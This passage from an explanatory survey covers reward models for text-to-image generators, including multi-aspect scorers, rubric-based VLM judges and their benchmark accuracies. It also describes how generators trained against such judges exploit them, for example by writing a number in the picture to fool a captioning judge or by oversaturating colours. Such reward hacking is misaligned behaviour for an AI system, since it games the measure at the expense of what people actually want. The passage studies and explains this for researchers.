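The cap on the ICT score also means that unwanted additions may not lower it. If a passer-by walks through the umbrella picture, everything in the prompt is still there. Ba and colleagues show that a generator tuned on ICT keeps its pictures plain when the prompt includes a word like "simple", but the umbrella prompt has no such word. Ban and colleagues score these aspects separately. Their preference reward covers general visual quality, a second score checks that the requested content is present, and a third penalises additions the user wouldn't want. A passer-by can then be welcome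 on an Impressionist country road and still lower the score of the picture of the woman and her two dogs.

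## Can one model be trained to score several aspects?

If people label each aspect separately, one reward model can learn to give separate scores for prompt fidelity, aesthetic quality and artifacts. Researchers have built such models since at least 2024, and they are the most direct challenge to the claim that no single judge is enough. In the clearest test so far, one shared network beat separate models trained on one aspect each, and it did so on every aspect. Most newer models appear to do even better on overall preference, but few come with accuracy figures for each aspect.

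### A model that takes the aspect as an input

Zhang and colleagues trained the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) on their dataset of separate ratings. MPS is a version of CLIP that takes a list of words describing the aspect to judge, along with the image and the prompt. The list for aesthetic quality includes "light", "color" and "tone". The list for detail includes "face", "hands" and "limbs", and the one for prompt fidelity includes "quantity", "attributes" and "position".

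MPS compares the list with each word of the prompt and drops the prompt words that have little to do with the aspect. The image features then draw on the remaining words through cross-attention:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the patches of the image, $K$ and $V$ come from the words of the prompt, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The mask $M$ is 0 for kept words and $-\infty$ for dropped words, so dropped words get a weight of exactly zero. With the umbrella prompt, the mask might keep "two" and "beside" for a question about prompt fidelity, and "red" and "watercolour" for one about aesthetic quality. The network is otherwise the same for every aspect.

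The table shows how often each judge agreed with the annotators on 10,000 test pairs.

| Judge | Overall | Aesthetic quality | Prompt fidelity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six older judges in each column | 69.5 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 62.1 |
| Same data and cross-attention, no aspect input | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 |
| Four separate models of the MPS design | 73.5 | 80.5 | 79.7 | 76.8 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

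The top row is a generous baseline, since it uses the LAION predictor's result for aesthetic quality and CLIP's for prompt fidelity. MPS still scores about a point higher on both aspects, and 23 points higher on detail.

The comparison with four separate models is more informative, because they have the same design and training images as the shared model. The shared model scored higher on all four measures, by 0.7 points overall and 8.4 on detail. Zhang and colleagues think learning all the aspects together gave the network more annotations to generalise from. That seems plausible, since a network that has to find the hands to judge detail can also use them to judge whether the woman is holding the umbrella.

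The test pairs came from the same pool of annotators and mostly the same generators as the training pairs, so these accuracies would probably be lower on newer images. But this affects the separate models just as much as the shared one.

### Cheaper labels and marked regions

Collecting four ratings for each pair is expensive. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) had GPT-4 Vision rate the images instead of people. Their dataset, VisionPrefer, has 1.2 million preferences covering prompt following, aesthetic quality, harmlessness and "fidelity", which here means that objects have the right shape. GPT-4 Vision also explained each rating.

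VP-Score, the reward model trained on this data, discards most of this information because it learns from the average of the four ratings and returns one number. If an unsafe picture gets 5, 5, 5 and 1, and a safe one gets 4, 4, 3 and 4, the averages are 4.0 and 3.75, so the model learns to prefer the unsafe picture.

VP-Score still predicts human votes well. It has the same architecture as ImageReward but was more accurate on the test pairs from ImageReward (66.3% vs. 65.1%), HPSv2 (79.4% vs. 74.0%) and PickScore (67.1% vs. 61.1%). This shows that a VLM can supply useful labels. But VP-Score was also trained on almost nine times as many preferences as ImageReward, so the comparison doesn't show whether splitting the labels into aspects helped.

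Rich human feedback, a dataset and model from 2024, adds the locations of flaws to the scores. On about 18,000 generated images, annotators marked the regions that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, and the prompt words that weren't depicted correctly. A model trained on these marks predicts a heat map along with its scores. For image C, the map should highlight the hand, which a score of 3 for artifacts wouldn't identify. An inpainting model could then redraw only that region.

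### Fixed questions, and a VLM that reasons first

VisionReward breaks the judgement into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and adds up the answers with a weight for each. If $a_i$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the score is

$$s=\sum_i w_i a_i$$

Image C scores lower because of a question about hands, and anyone can trace the lower score to that answer. But the questions and weights are the same for every prompt, so the checklist can't give more weight to the number of dogs when the prompt specifies how many, as this one does.

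UnifiedReward is a VLM trained for several judging tasks. A later version, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons in words before giving a verdict, but its criteria are still fixed. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of both built on the same 9-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen3.5-9B. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, reasoning raised accuracy from 57.9% to 65.5%, but Qwen3.5-9B without this training got 66.3% when prompted to reason before comparing the two images. Training helped more on GenAI-Bench, where the untrained model got 63.3% and UnifiedReward-Think got 72.8%.

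### Z-Reward and the 3.8 that looks like a 4

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba, trains one model to score prompt fidelity, realism, aesthetic quality and physical plausibility. Annotators rate each aspect from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Their instructions include 15 to 20 example images for every whole-number score on every aspect. After scoring the images for a prompt, the annotators compare those with similar scores and adjust the scores by half a point where they can tell the images apart.

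The reward model can't work the same way. At 1,024 tokens per image, 15 examples for each of the five scores on each of the four aspects would alone take up 307,200 tokens. The model also has to score each image on its own. It therefore has to learn the scale during training.

The method uses a teacher and a student. The teacher, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, reasons in words about one aspect and then assigns a probability $q(s)$ to each possible score $s$. The final score is the mean of this distribution:

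$$\mu=\sum_s s\,q(s)$$

Suppose the teacher assigns image A's aesthetic quality a 10% chance of being a 3, 60% of being a 4 and 30% of being a 5, for a mean of 4.2. For image C, it assigns the same scores 30%, 60% and 10%, for a mean of 3.8. A judge that output only the most likely score would give both images a 4, and a generator in training would get no signal from the difference.

The teacher's training reward depends on how close $\mu$ is to the human score, and on whether the gap in $\mu$ between two images for the same prompt matches the gap between their human scores. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, is lower when the model overstates the gap. If people rated two images 4.0 and 3.5, a model that put them 0.5 apart in the same order would have a loss of 0.47, while one that put them 2 points apart would have a loss of only 0.13. Overstating the gap does not harm ranking, but it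 distorts a scale on which each image's score should be meaningful on its own.

The 9-billion-parameter student learns to reproduce the teacher's distribution without the reasoning. It outputs one token, while a model that reasons first outputs about 750. The student's score is also differentiable, so developers can backpropagate from it into a generator.

Jin and colleagues tested both models on images that their own annotators had rated. The table gives the percentage of image pairs from the same prompt that each model ranked as people did.

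| Training | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the scores | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| RewardDance, an earlier method | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Z-Reward's training for the teacher | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Learning from the 27B teacher | – | 88.6 |

The small model gains the most from the teacher and scores within a point of a model three times its size. Cost is therefore a weak reason to reject a judge that covers several aspects.

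Much of the improvement is on pairs of images that people scored similarly. When the human scores differed by more than half a point, the untrained 27B model was already right 95.4% of the time, and training raised this to 98.9%. Similarly scored pairs still matter for reinforcement learning, though, because the images it compares are often similar.

The test has two large gaps. Every competitor started from the same Qwen3.5 models and was tested on private data, so there is no direct comparison with HPSv3 or a frontier VLM. Jin and colleagues don't break the accuracy down by aspect, so a model could reach 88.6% by being excellent on aesthetic quality and mediocre on physical plausibility.

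They also used the student to train an image generator by backpropagation. All four scores rose, with realism and aesthetic quality improving faster at first than prompt fidelity and physical plausibility. The same judge supplied both the reward and these scores, so the human test is better evidence. On 400 prompts, professional annotators preferred the tuned generator to its version before this stage by a net 41.3 percentage points (wins minus losses). If they had called 20% of the pairs equal, that would mean about 61% wins and 19% losses. Because the test compared the generator only with its earlier version, it doesn't show that four scores make a better reward than one.

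### Learning criteria from annotators

Fixed aspects leave out whatever is specific to a request. For DyCoRM, Qian and colleagues had annotators write criteria for each prompt and pair of images. One annotator proposed five criteria, and others revised the list until three in a row accepted it. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The dataset has 23,378 pairs and 94,572 criteria.

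DyCoRM is trained in two stages, first to write such criteria and then to compare two images on a given criterion. On held-out pairs, it agreed with people on a single criterion 69.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5 and 51.1% for HPSv3. Ties were allowed, so random guessing among the three answers would be right about a third of the time. On overall preference, DyCoRM scored 79.1% and HPSv3 scored 73.2%.

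These comparisons may be unreliable. For 15 of the 16 competing judges, accuracy on single criteria is exactly 1.3 points higher when people preferred the first image than when they preferred the second. Models as different as CLIPScore and GPT-5 are unlikely to produce the same gap by chance. Qian and colleagues also gave specialised scorers the criterion by adding it to the prompt. They apparently did this even for MPS, which has a separate input for aspects.

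DyCoRM and HPSv3 score within 0.6 points of each other on four older test sets, where HPSv3's figures match those published elsewhere. So giving a model the criteria seems to help little in predicting overall votes. This doesn't count against DyCoRM, which is mainly meant for judging images on a narrower question when the user has one.

### One list of rules for every prompt

*AutoRubric-T2I* also learns criteria, but uses a single list of them for all prompts. A VLM looks at pairs that people have judged, explains why they might have preferred the winner, and turns each explanation into a general rule, such as requiring the number of objects to match the prompt. A VLM then scores every image on every rule by its probability of answering "yes".

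The remaining problem is to choose the rules and their weights. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the difference between the two images' scores on rule $j$ for pair $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. The method minimises

$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j|\;-\;\sum_i \log\sigma\Big(z_i\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_{ij}\Big)$$

The second term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the weighted rules in place of a neural network's score. The first term penalizes weights in proportion to their size, which pushes the weights of useless or duplicate rules to exactly zero. The method also drops rules with negative weights, because satisfying a rule should never lower the reward. It then finds pairs that the current rules misrank, has the VLM propose rules that would correct them, and repeats the process.

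The reported gain over an unguided VLM depends on how ties are counted. Scoring one image at a time, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 26.5% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* because it gave so many images the same score. Counting each tie as half a point raises that to 58.0%. With the rules, the model got 62.5%, so by this count the rules added about 4.5 points. They helped a stronger judge less. Gemini 3 Flash got 71.4% with the rules and 70.8% by comparing the two images directly.

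HPSv3 still predicted votes on its own test set much better than the small VLM with rules did (74.0% to 63.9%), so a list of rules learned from 256 pairs can't replace a million votes when the test pairs resemble the ones voted on. But on the unfamiliar pairs of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the VLM with rules beat HPSv3 by 3.1 points.

As a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the rules led to better overall prompt fidelity than HPSv3's score did, though not in every part of it. The comparison used short prompts from TIIF, a benchmark of how well generators follow instructions.

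| Part of the benchmark | Before tuning | Tuned on HPSv3 | Tuned on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 78.0 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Relations | 76.6 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
| Reasoning | 66.8 | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| Attributes and reasoning together | 60.4 | 57.4 | 58.3 |
| Written text | 45.7 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Style | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Overall | 65.3 | 68.8 | 71.6 |

Most of the advantage comes from reasoning. The tuned generator got slightly worse at relations and at prompts that combine attributes with reasoning, so even explicit rules didn't produce a Pareto improvement. When 30 people compared four versions of the generator on only 20 prompts, they chose the one tuned on the rules 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

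*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit for strong judges. Its method also has a VLM explain known preferences, then checks that each explanation leads to the correct choice and merges those that pass into a single rubric for the task. With the rubric, GPT-5 rose from 70.5% to 74.7% on the same benchmark, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75.1% to 78.9%. Neither model needed any training, so both must already have been able to detect many of the relevant differences without using them properly.

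However, these scores are only safe to compare within one paper, since a difference of a few points between papers means little. On the same benchmark, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* lists 57.6% for the plain 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL comparing two images, while *AutoRubric-T2I* lists 59.4% and *RubricRM* 61.2%.

### RubricRM on the umbrella pictures

Kan and colleagues go further and have the judge write a new rubric for every comparison. RubricRM receives the prompt and two images. It lists the criteria that matter, gives each a weight $w_i$, describes what the scores from 0 to 4 mean, and then scores both images. The weights sum to 1, and an image's total is

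$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i s_i$$

For the umbrella prompt, an invented rubric might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right objects and numbers | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Anatomy | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Image B, the flat but correct one, wins. Image A comes last because the prompt asked for two dogs and the rubric gives that requirement the most weight. The model could choose other weights for a looser prompt, which avoids the problem of applying one fixed formula to both strict and open requests.

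Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the training examples. For each of about 32,000 pairs, it received the prompt, the images and the human verdict, and wrote a rubric with scores to match. Kan and colleagues discarded any example whose totals contradicted the verdict. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3.5 on about half the examples and used the rest for reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement stage rewards each criterion separately. For the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot", the model picked the right image but ranked the two images backwards on how well they showed the theme. Gemini had scored them 4 and 2, and the model scored them 2 and 3. The model earned 0.06 out of 1 on that criterion, which lowered its total reward to 0.63. It would have earned the full reward if only the final choice had counted.

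A small model with a rubric is close to the best general VLMs on overall preference. The 9-billion-parameter RubricRM scored 72.0% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, compared with 74.4% for its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 69.2% for UnifiedReward-Flex, the best earlier reward model in the comparison. On GenAI-Bench, RubricRM led UnifiedReward-Flex by only 0.7 points.

Kan and colleagues give results by aspect only for a sister model that judges edited images. For following the instruction, it agreed with people on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 85.9% for EditReward, a specialised scorer that returns one number. The figures were 79.7% and 67.2% for leaving the rest of the picture alone, and 87.7% and 80.4% for overall quality. As with MPS, the gain was largest on the aspect where the older scorer was weakest.

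### Scoring one image at a time with its own criteria

RubricRM always needs two images, which makes it awkward for GRPO, where comparing every pair in a group takes many judgements. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that writes criteria for a single image. It lists yes-or-no checks specific to each case under prompt fidelity, visual quality and aesthetics, answers them, summarises the answers under each heading and gives one score.

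They had the same problem with the Bradley-Terry formula as Jin and colleagues. When they rewarded the model for widening the gap between its scores for the better and the worse image, the scores drifted toward the two ends of the scale. To fix this, they have the model score each image several times. A score for the better image earns a reward only if it beats the worse image's average by a set margin, and a larger lead earns no extra reward.

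The training raised Qwen3.5-9B from 59.4% to 67.9% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, excluding ties. RubricRM, with a backbone of the same size, scored 72.0%, but it received both images as input. The four-point gap may be acceptable for a judge that needs only one evaluation per image.

When used as a reward, the judge improved all three generators that Bai and colleagues tried. FLUX.1-dev, for example, went from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval and from 70.8 to 77.6 on TIIF's short prompts. But the four benchmarks mainly measure prompt fidelity, so these results don't show whether the generators improved on aesthetics or visual quality, which the judge also scores.

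### Does finer feedback make a better judge?

A judge with several scores is only worthwhile if it learns something from the extra labels. Kan and colleagues tested this fairly directly by training the same models on the same pairs, either with the full rubrics and scores or with only the human verdict.

| Model | Training labels | *Multimodal RewardBench 2* | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, rechecked labels |
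|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Verdict only | 65.1 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| 4B | Rubrics and scores | 70.1 | 72.0 | 82.9 |
| 9B | Verdict only | 66.4 | 71.1 | 80.9 |
| 9B | Rubrics and scores | 70.3 | 73.0 | 83.2 |

The rubrics helped every time, by 1.9 to 5.1 points. For image editing, they helped in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, the 4B model did 2.1 points better with verdicts only.

However, the rubrics add more than detail to the human verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, and it is a better judge than either student, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge. The students trained on rubrics also write an analysis before deciding, which the others don't. A fairer control would have Gemini explain each verdict freely, without criteria or weights.

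DyCoRM gives a smaller estimate without a VLM teacher. When Qian and colleagues left out the stage in which the model learns to write criteria, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on single criteria and 0.6 overall. Leaving out training on several criteria at once barely changed accuracy on single criteria (69.9%, up from 69.7%) but lowered accuracy on several together by 4.1 points.

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) tested the premise with both real and synthetic preferences, with mixed results. Finer feedback helped in controlled settings where the relevant attributes were known, but with a fixed budget it sometimes led to a worse reward model than simple votes did. Part of the reason may be that finer feedback takes longer to collect. If rating four aspects takes three times as long as one overall vote, a budget that pays for 30,000 votes pays for only 10,000 sets of ratings, which cover fewer prompts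 and fewer kinds of fault.

The case for finer labels is good when someone wants to know about a particular aspect. It is weaker when the only goal is to predict which image people will choose, because a few million cheap votes may work just as well for that.

### Labels that leak into one another

Labels for separate aspects aren't fully independent. If a rater's liking for a picture affects the other scores, a model trained on those scores will learn the same bias. Z-Reward's example images should reduce this bias, since they tie each score to particular faults. RubricRM's procedure may increase it, because Gemini was given the winning image before it scored the criteria, and only examples that agreed with the verdict were kept. If image A had won its vote because of its charm, Gemini could have reached the required total by penalizing the missing dog too lightly.

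Gemini didn't always do so. For the overhead shot, it gave the losing image twice the winner's score for showing the theme, but picked the winner for its camera angle. But nobody has checked how often its scores for each criterion match those people would give. Having people rate even a few hundred of these pairs on each criterion would show how often they do.

Some newer judges are not trained to score safety. Kan and colleagues sorted the criteria in RubricRM's text-to-image training data into twelve groups, including anatomy, lighting, composition and written text, but none is about safety. Z-Reward's four aspects also leave it out. This gap is easy to fill, since VisionPrefer has labels for harmlessness, and LLaVA-Reward, a VLM-based judge from 2025, learned to score safety alongside prompt fidelity and artifacts. Teams that tune image models with the newer judges would have to add a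 safety score themselves.

### The weights come back

GRPO and backpropagation usually start from one number per image, so the separate scores have to be combined before training. VP-Score averages them. Jin and colleagues say only that the way Z-Reward combines its four scores depends on the task. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reduces its whole rubric to a win or a loss.

RubricRM's weights fit the prompt, but they aren't stable. When Kan and colleagues had it write several rubrics for the same instruction, the weights on matching criteria differed by 0.10 on average. In the umbrella table, moving 0.1 of the weight from anatomy to aesthetic quality gives image B 3.2 and image C 3.4, so image C now wins despite its six fingers, with every criterion's score unchanged. Averaging over several rubrics would steady the weights but take several times the compute.

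The separate scores are useful even if training needs a single number. A developer can see that the anatomy score is falling while the total rises, and change how the scores are weighted.

### One backbone behind every score

Four scores from one network are not independent. If the vision encoder blurs the woman's hand, none of the scores for anatomy, realism and aesthetic quality will reflect the sixth finger. Many of these judges also share base models. RubricRM, Z-Reward's student and the judge that Bai and colleagues trained all come in versions built on Qwen3.5-9B, so they may well miss some of the same flaws.

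How serious this is depends on whether the backbone lacks the information or the model has not learned to use it. The MPS results point to the second explanation, at least for some faults. The CLIP-based model got 58.8% on detail without an aspect input and 85.2% with one, using the same kind of encoder and the same images. Most of what had looked like a limit of the encoder came from using one score for four different judgments. The earlier anatomy test with rendered bodies points to the first explanation, since a VLM trained specifically for that task still got only 57.6%. Better labels can probably help a judge detect many of the faults that current judges miss, but detecting impossible joints may require a better backbone.

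## What happens to a generator trained against one judge?

A judge that fails to detect a sixth finger will pick the wrong picture from some pairs. Training a generator on that judge's scores has wider effects, because it changes which pictures the generator makes.

Each reinforcement learning update makes the generator more likely to produce images like those that scored well, whatever the reason for their scores. Any feature that separates high-scoring images from low-scoring ones becomes more common, including features that the judge rewards by mistake.

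Suppose a generator makes four versions of the umbrella picture, and the judge's score rises with vivid colour but doesn't depend on the hands.

| Version | Colours | Fingers | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muted | Five | 1.0 | −1 |
| 2 | Muted | Six | 1.0 | −1 |
| 3 | Vivid | Five | 1.4 | +1 |
| 4 | Vivid | Six | 1.4 | +1 |

The update makes vivid colours more common. It raises the probability of six-fingered hands once and lowers it once, so they stay about as common as before, and image C keeps its extra finger however long the training runs. If the vivid pictures had six fingers more often than the muted ones, the same update would make extra fingers more common.

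In the next round, most of the pictures are vivid, and the most vivid of those score highest. Voters may well have liked a bit more colour, but training continues past the point where they would have stopped liking it, toward pictures unlike any in the judge's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper's notation, $r^*$ is what people actually want and $\tilde r$ is the judge's score. Reward hacking is training that raises the average of $\tilde r$ while lowering the average of $r^*$.

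Strictly, not every loss of quality is reward hacking. An object detector isn't meant to measure beauty, so if a generator trained on one makes duller pictures, that is a side effect of leaving beauty out of the reward. If a score for overall human preference rises while the pictures match their prompts less well, that is reward hacking, because people's preferences depend partly on whether a picture matches its prompt. Many papers use "reward hacking" for both.

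### Training Janus-Pro on one reward at a time

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of reward hacking in this kind of training. They trained Janus-Pro, an open DeepSeek model that interprets and generates images, on one reward at a time. The rewards were HPSv2, Grounding DINO and the VLM fine-tuned to check prompt fidelity. They trained for about 3,000 steps and used eight scores to track the images throughout.

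When the generator was trained with HPSv2 as the reward, its HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores rose, but its Grounding DINO and fine-tuned VLM scores clearly fell. The pictures had oversaturated colours and less accurate objects. The published curves for this run stop at 1,200 steps because the scores collapsed soon afterwards.

When Grounding DINO or the fine-tuned VLM was the reward, its score rose steadily, while HPSv2, the LAION score and DeQA (a measure of picture quality) fell. Generators trained this way made plain scenes built around the requested objects, which are presumably easy for a detector to recognise. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently in any run. The pattern was much the same when Janus-Pro had 7 billion parameters instead of 1 billion.

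Distorted structures appeared under every reward, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The evidence for this is mostly example pictures. Hong and colleagues also tracked a score based on answers to their question about artifacts, and it didn't improve meaningfully in any run. So training on these rewards failed to remove artifacts, but it's less clear that it added any.

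The single rewards look better in the benchmark results than in the training curves. GPT-4o scored the pictures for WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. "Consistency" here means how well a picture shows what the prompt implies.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
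| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |

Every reward improved the small generator on all three measures. Aesthetic quality rose even after training on Grounding DINO, although the LAION predictor had scored it as a decline. A weak generator probably has so much room for improvement that almost any sensible reward helps. GPT-4o may also have missed distortions, since it judged anatomy badly in the tests with rendered bodies.

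The expected trade-off is clearer in the larger generator. Training it against HPSv2 raised its aesthetic score by 0.10, lowered its realism by 0.07 and slightly reduced its consistency. Training it against the fine-tuned VLM improved all three measures, so training against a single reward doesn't always make other aspects worse.

### Testing the judges on 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues' test of Grounding DINO on 202 pairs helps explain why artifacts remained. The table gives the results for all eight existing judges. A tie counts as half a point toward accuracy.

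| Judge | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Faulty picture scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA (picture quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

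With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so HPSv2 and DeQA are indistinguishable from chance. The LAION predictor and MANIQA scored below chance because they rated the faulty picture higher more often than not.

Two judges with similar accuracies can have quite different effects in training. Grounding DINO often tied, and a tie does not push the generator either way. When it did separate two pictures, it was right 78% of the time. HPSv2 never tied, so almost half of its comparisons would push a generator toward the fault. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the clean picture 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290. The fine-tuned VLM also scored the faulty picture higher, at 1.00 against 0.60. If GRPO compared just those two pictures, either reward would make the faulty one more likely.

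ImageReward did best of the eight, perhaps because its annotators considered picture fidelity when they ranked images. The test left out HPSv3 and the strongest general VLMs, so it shows a blind spot in widely used rewards rather than in every judge. The small VLM reached 0.80 when asked a better question.

### What the early methods ran into

Researchers saw reward hacking as soon as they started training image generators on scores. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), an early method for applying reinforcement learning to the denoising steps. One reward in the paper was the size of the compressed image file, and a generator trained to increase it eventually produced only noise.

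For another reward, the VLM LLaVA described each picture, and a program measured how well the description covered the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA's description used the written number, so the picture scored high despite having the wrong number of turtles. Black and colleagues had no general remedy, so they looked through the saved versions of each generator and chose the last one before the pictures deteriorated.

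ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published alongside ImageReward, backpropagates the score instead. In their example with 40 denoising steps, the scores were uniformly low during the first 15 steps and separated good pictures from bad ones only after the 30th. ReFL therefore applies the reward at a random point in the last ten steps. To prevent rapid overfitting, it also keeps training the generator on ordinary captioned images.

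*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward's gradient from the finished picture into the generator, to raise LAION scores more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. The pictures improved at first, then became nearly identical. Tuning on HPSv2 made them more colourful and less photographic, much like the oversaturated Janus-Pro pictures over two years later. A generator tuned on a mixture of scores also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. But some of the improvement was real, because that generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time.

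CLIP didn't work well as a reward either. Clark and colleagues found that the CLIP score rose while picture quality degraded after many steps. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked other scores during a similar run. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3% and the ICT score, which measures how much of the prompt is in the picture, was up 6.2%. Two preference scores had fallen, HPS by 2.8% and HP, which ignores the prompt, by 4.4%. Stopping after 200 steps would have kept almost half the CLIP gain (3.4%), with both preference scores down by less than 0.1%.

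### What a penalty for leaving the original model does

Flow-GRPO, from May 2025, brought GRPO to flow-matching models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% and its accuracy at rendering written text from 59% to 92%. Four other scores, which they tracked to detect reward hacking, hardly changed. They credit the KL penalty, which for a flow-matching model amounts to

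$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = w_t\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

at each denoising step. Here $v_\theta$ and $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the velocities that the tuned and original generators predict for the same noisy image $x_t$, and $w_t$ depends only on the step and the amount of noise. A change that moves the prediction twice as far costs four times as much.

The penalty keeps the generator's pictures similar to those it originally made, where the judge is more likely to be reliable. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) adds that the penalty helps the generator retain abilities that the reward doesn't measure. It also protects variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without it, picture quality held up but the pictures became very similar. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this kind of collapse follows from maximising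 the expected reward, however good the judge is. If one picture has the highest score, always producing that picture maximises the average.

A KL penalty can't repair the original generator's faults. If the judge gives image C and a five-fingered version of it the same score, the exact solution multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, $\exp(r/\beta)$, so their ratio stays the same for every $\beta$. The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike, so it penalizes adding the missing dog to image A.

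The KL penalty also slows training, and Liu and colleagues had to train for longer to match the reward of the unpenalised version. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the penalty is worth the extra time. Black and colleagues cite work on language models suggesting that it may do no more than stopping early, while Liu and colleagues found that the two weren't equivalent. Clark and colleagues preferred to multiply the small matrices that training adds to the generator by a number below 1, which blends the tuned and original models. One training run is enough to try every strength this way, whereas a KL penalty needs a new run for each value of $\beta$.

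For some methods, the penalty also keeps training from breaking down. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, found that DiffusionNFT, an alternative to Flow-GRPO, became unstable and eventually failed without its KL penalty. Their variant stayed stable without the penalty and reached a higher reward in 60 GPU hours than the original DiffusionNFT did in 160. This comparison uses the training reward, so it measures how quickly each method optimises the score, not whether the images improved.

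Pref-GRPO, also from 2025, addresses a weakness in GRPO. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, so three pictures scoring 1.400, 1.401 and 1.402 get advantages of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, the same as if they had scored 1, 2 and 3. Differences that are mostly noise can then drive the training. Pref-GRPO has a judge compare the pictures in pairs and uses each picture's share of wins as its reward. This should help when the scores are noisy, but it can't help much with a consistent bias, because a judge that always picks the more saturated picture will give the most saturated one the most wins.

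Ba and colleagues instead blame the usual loss for subtracting the reward from the same constant target for every prompt, although some prompts can't reach scores as high as others. Achievable scores do differ, but the constant disappears from the gradient, so changing it would not change the training. A separate target for each prompt may still help if it makes the gradient shrink as the score approaches what that prompt can realistically reach.

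### Selection, preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n selection is the method least affected by the judge's mistakes. Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures have some fault, and the judge always scores those pictures highest. With four candidates, the chance that a faulty picture wins is $1-0.99^4$, or about 4%. With 50 candidates, it is about 39%. In reinforcement learning, the number of candidates doesn't limit the effect. If the fault earns one extra point of reward and the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the fault by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so more than 99% of the pictures have it.

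Reinforcement learning can also improve a generator in ways that selection can't. In Black and colleagues' tests, the original Stable Diffusion never succeeded at the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", but DDPO improved on such prompts by applying what it had learned from easier ones.

Selecting the best of several pictures works well when the generator already makes good ones sometimes. Xu and colleagues had ImageReward choose the top three from 9, 25 or 64 pictures, and people preferred its choices to random ones 77.1% of the time on average.

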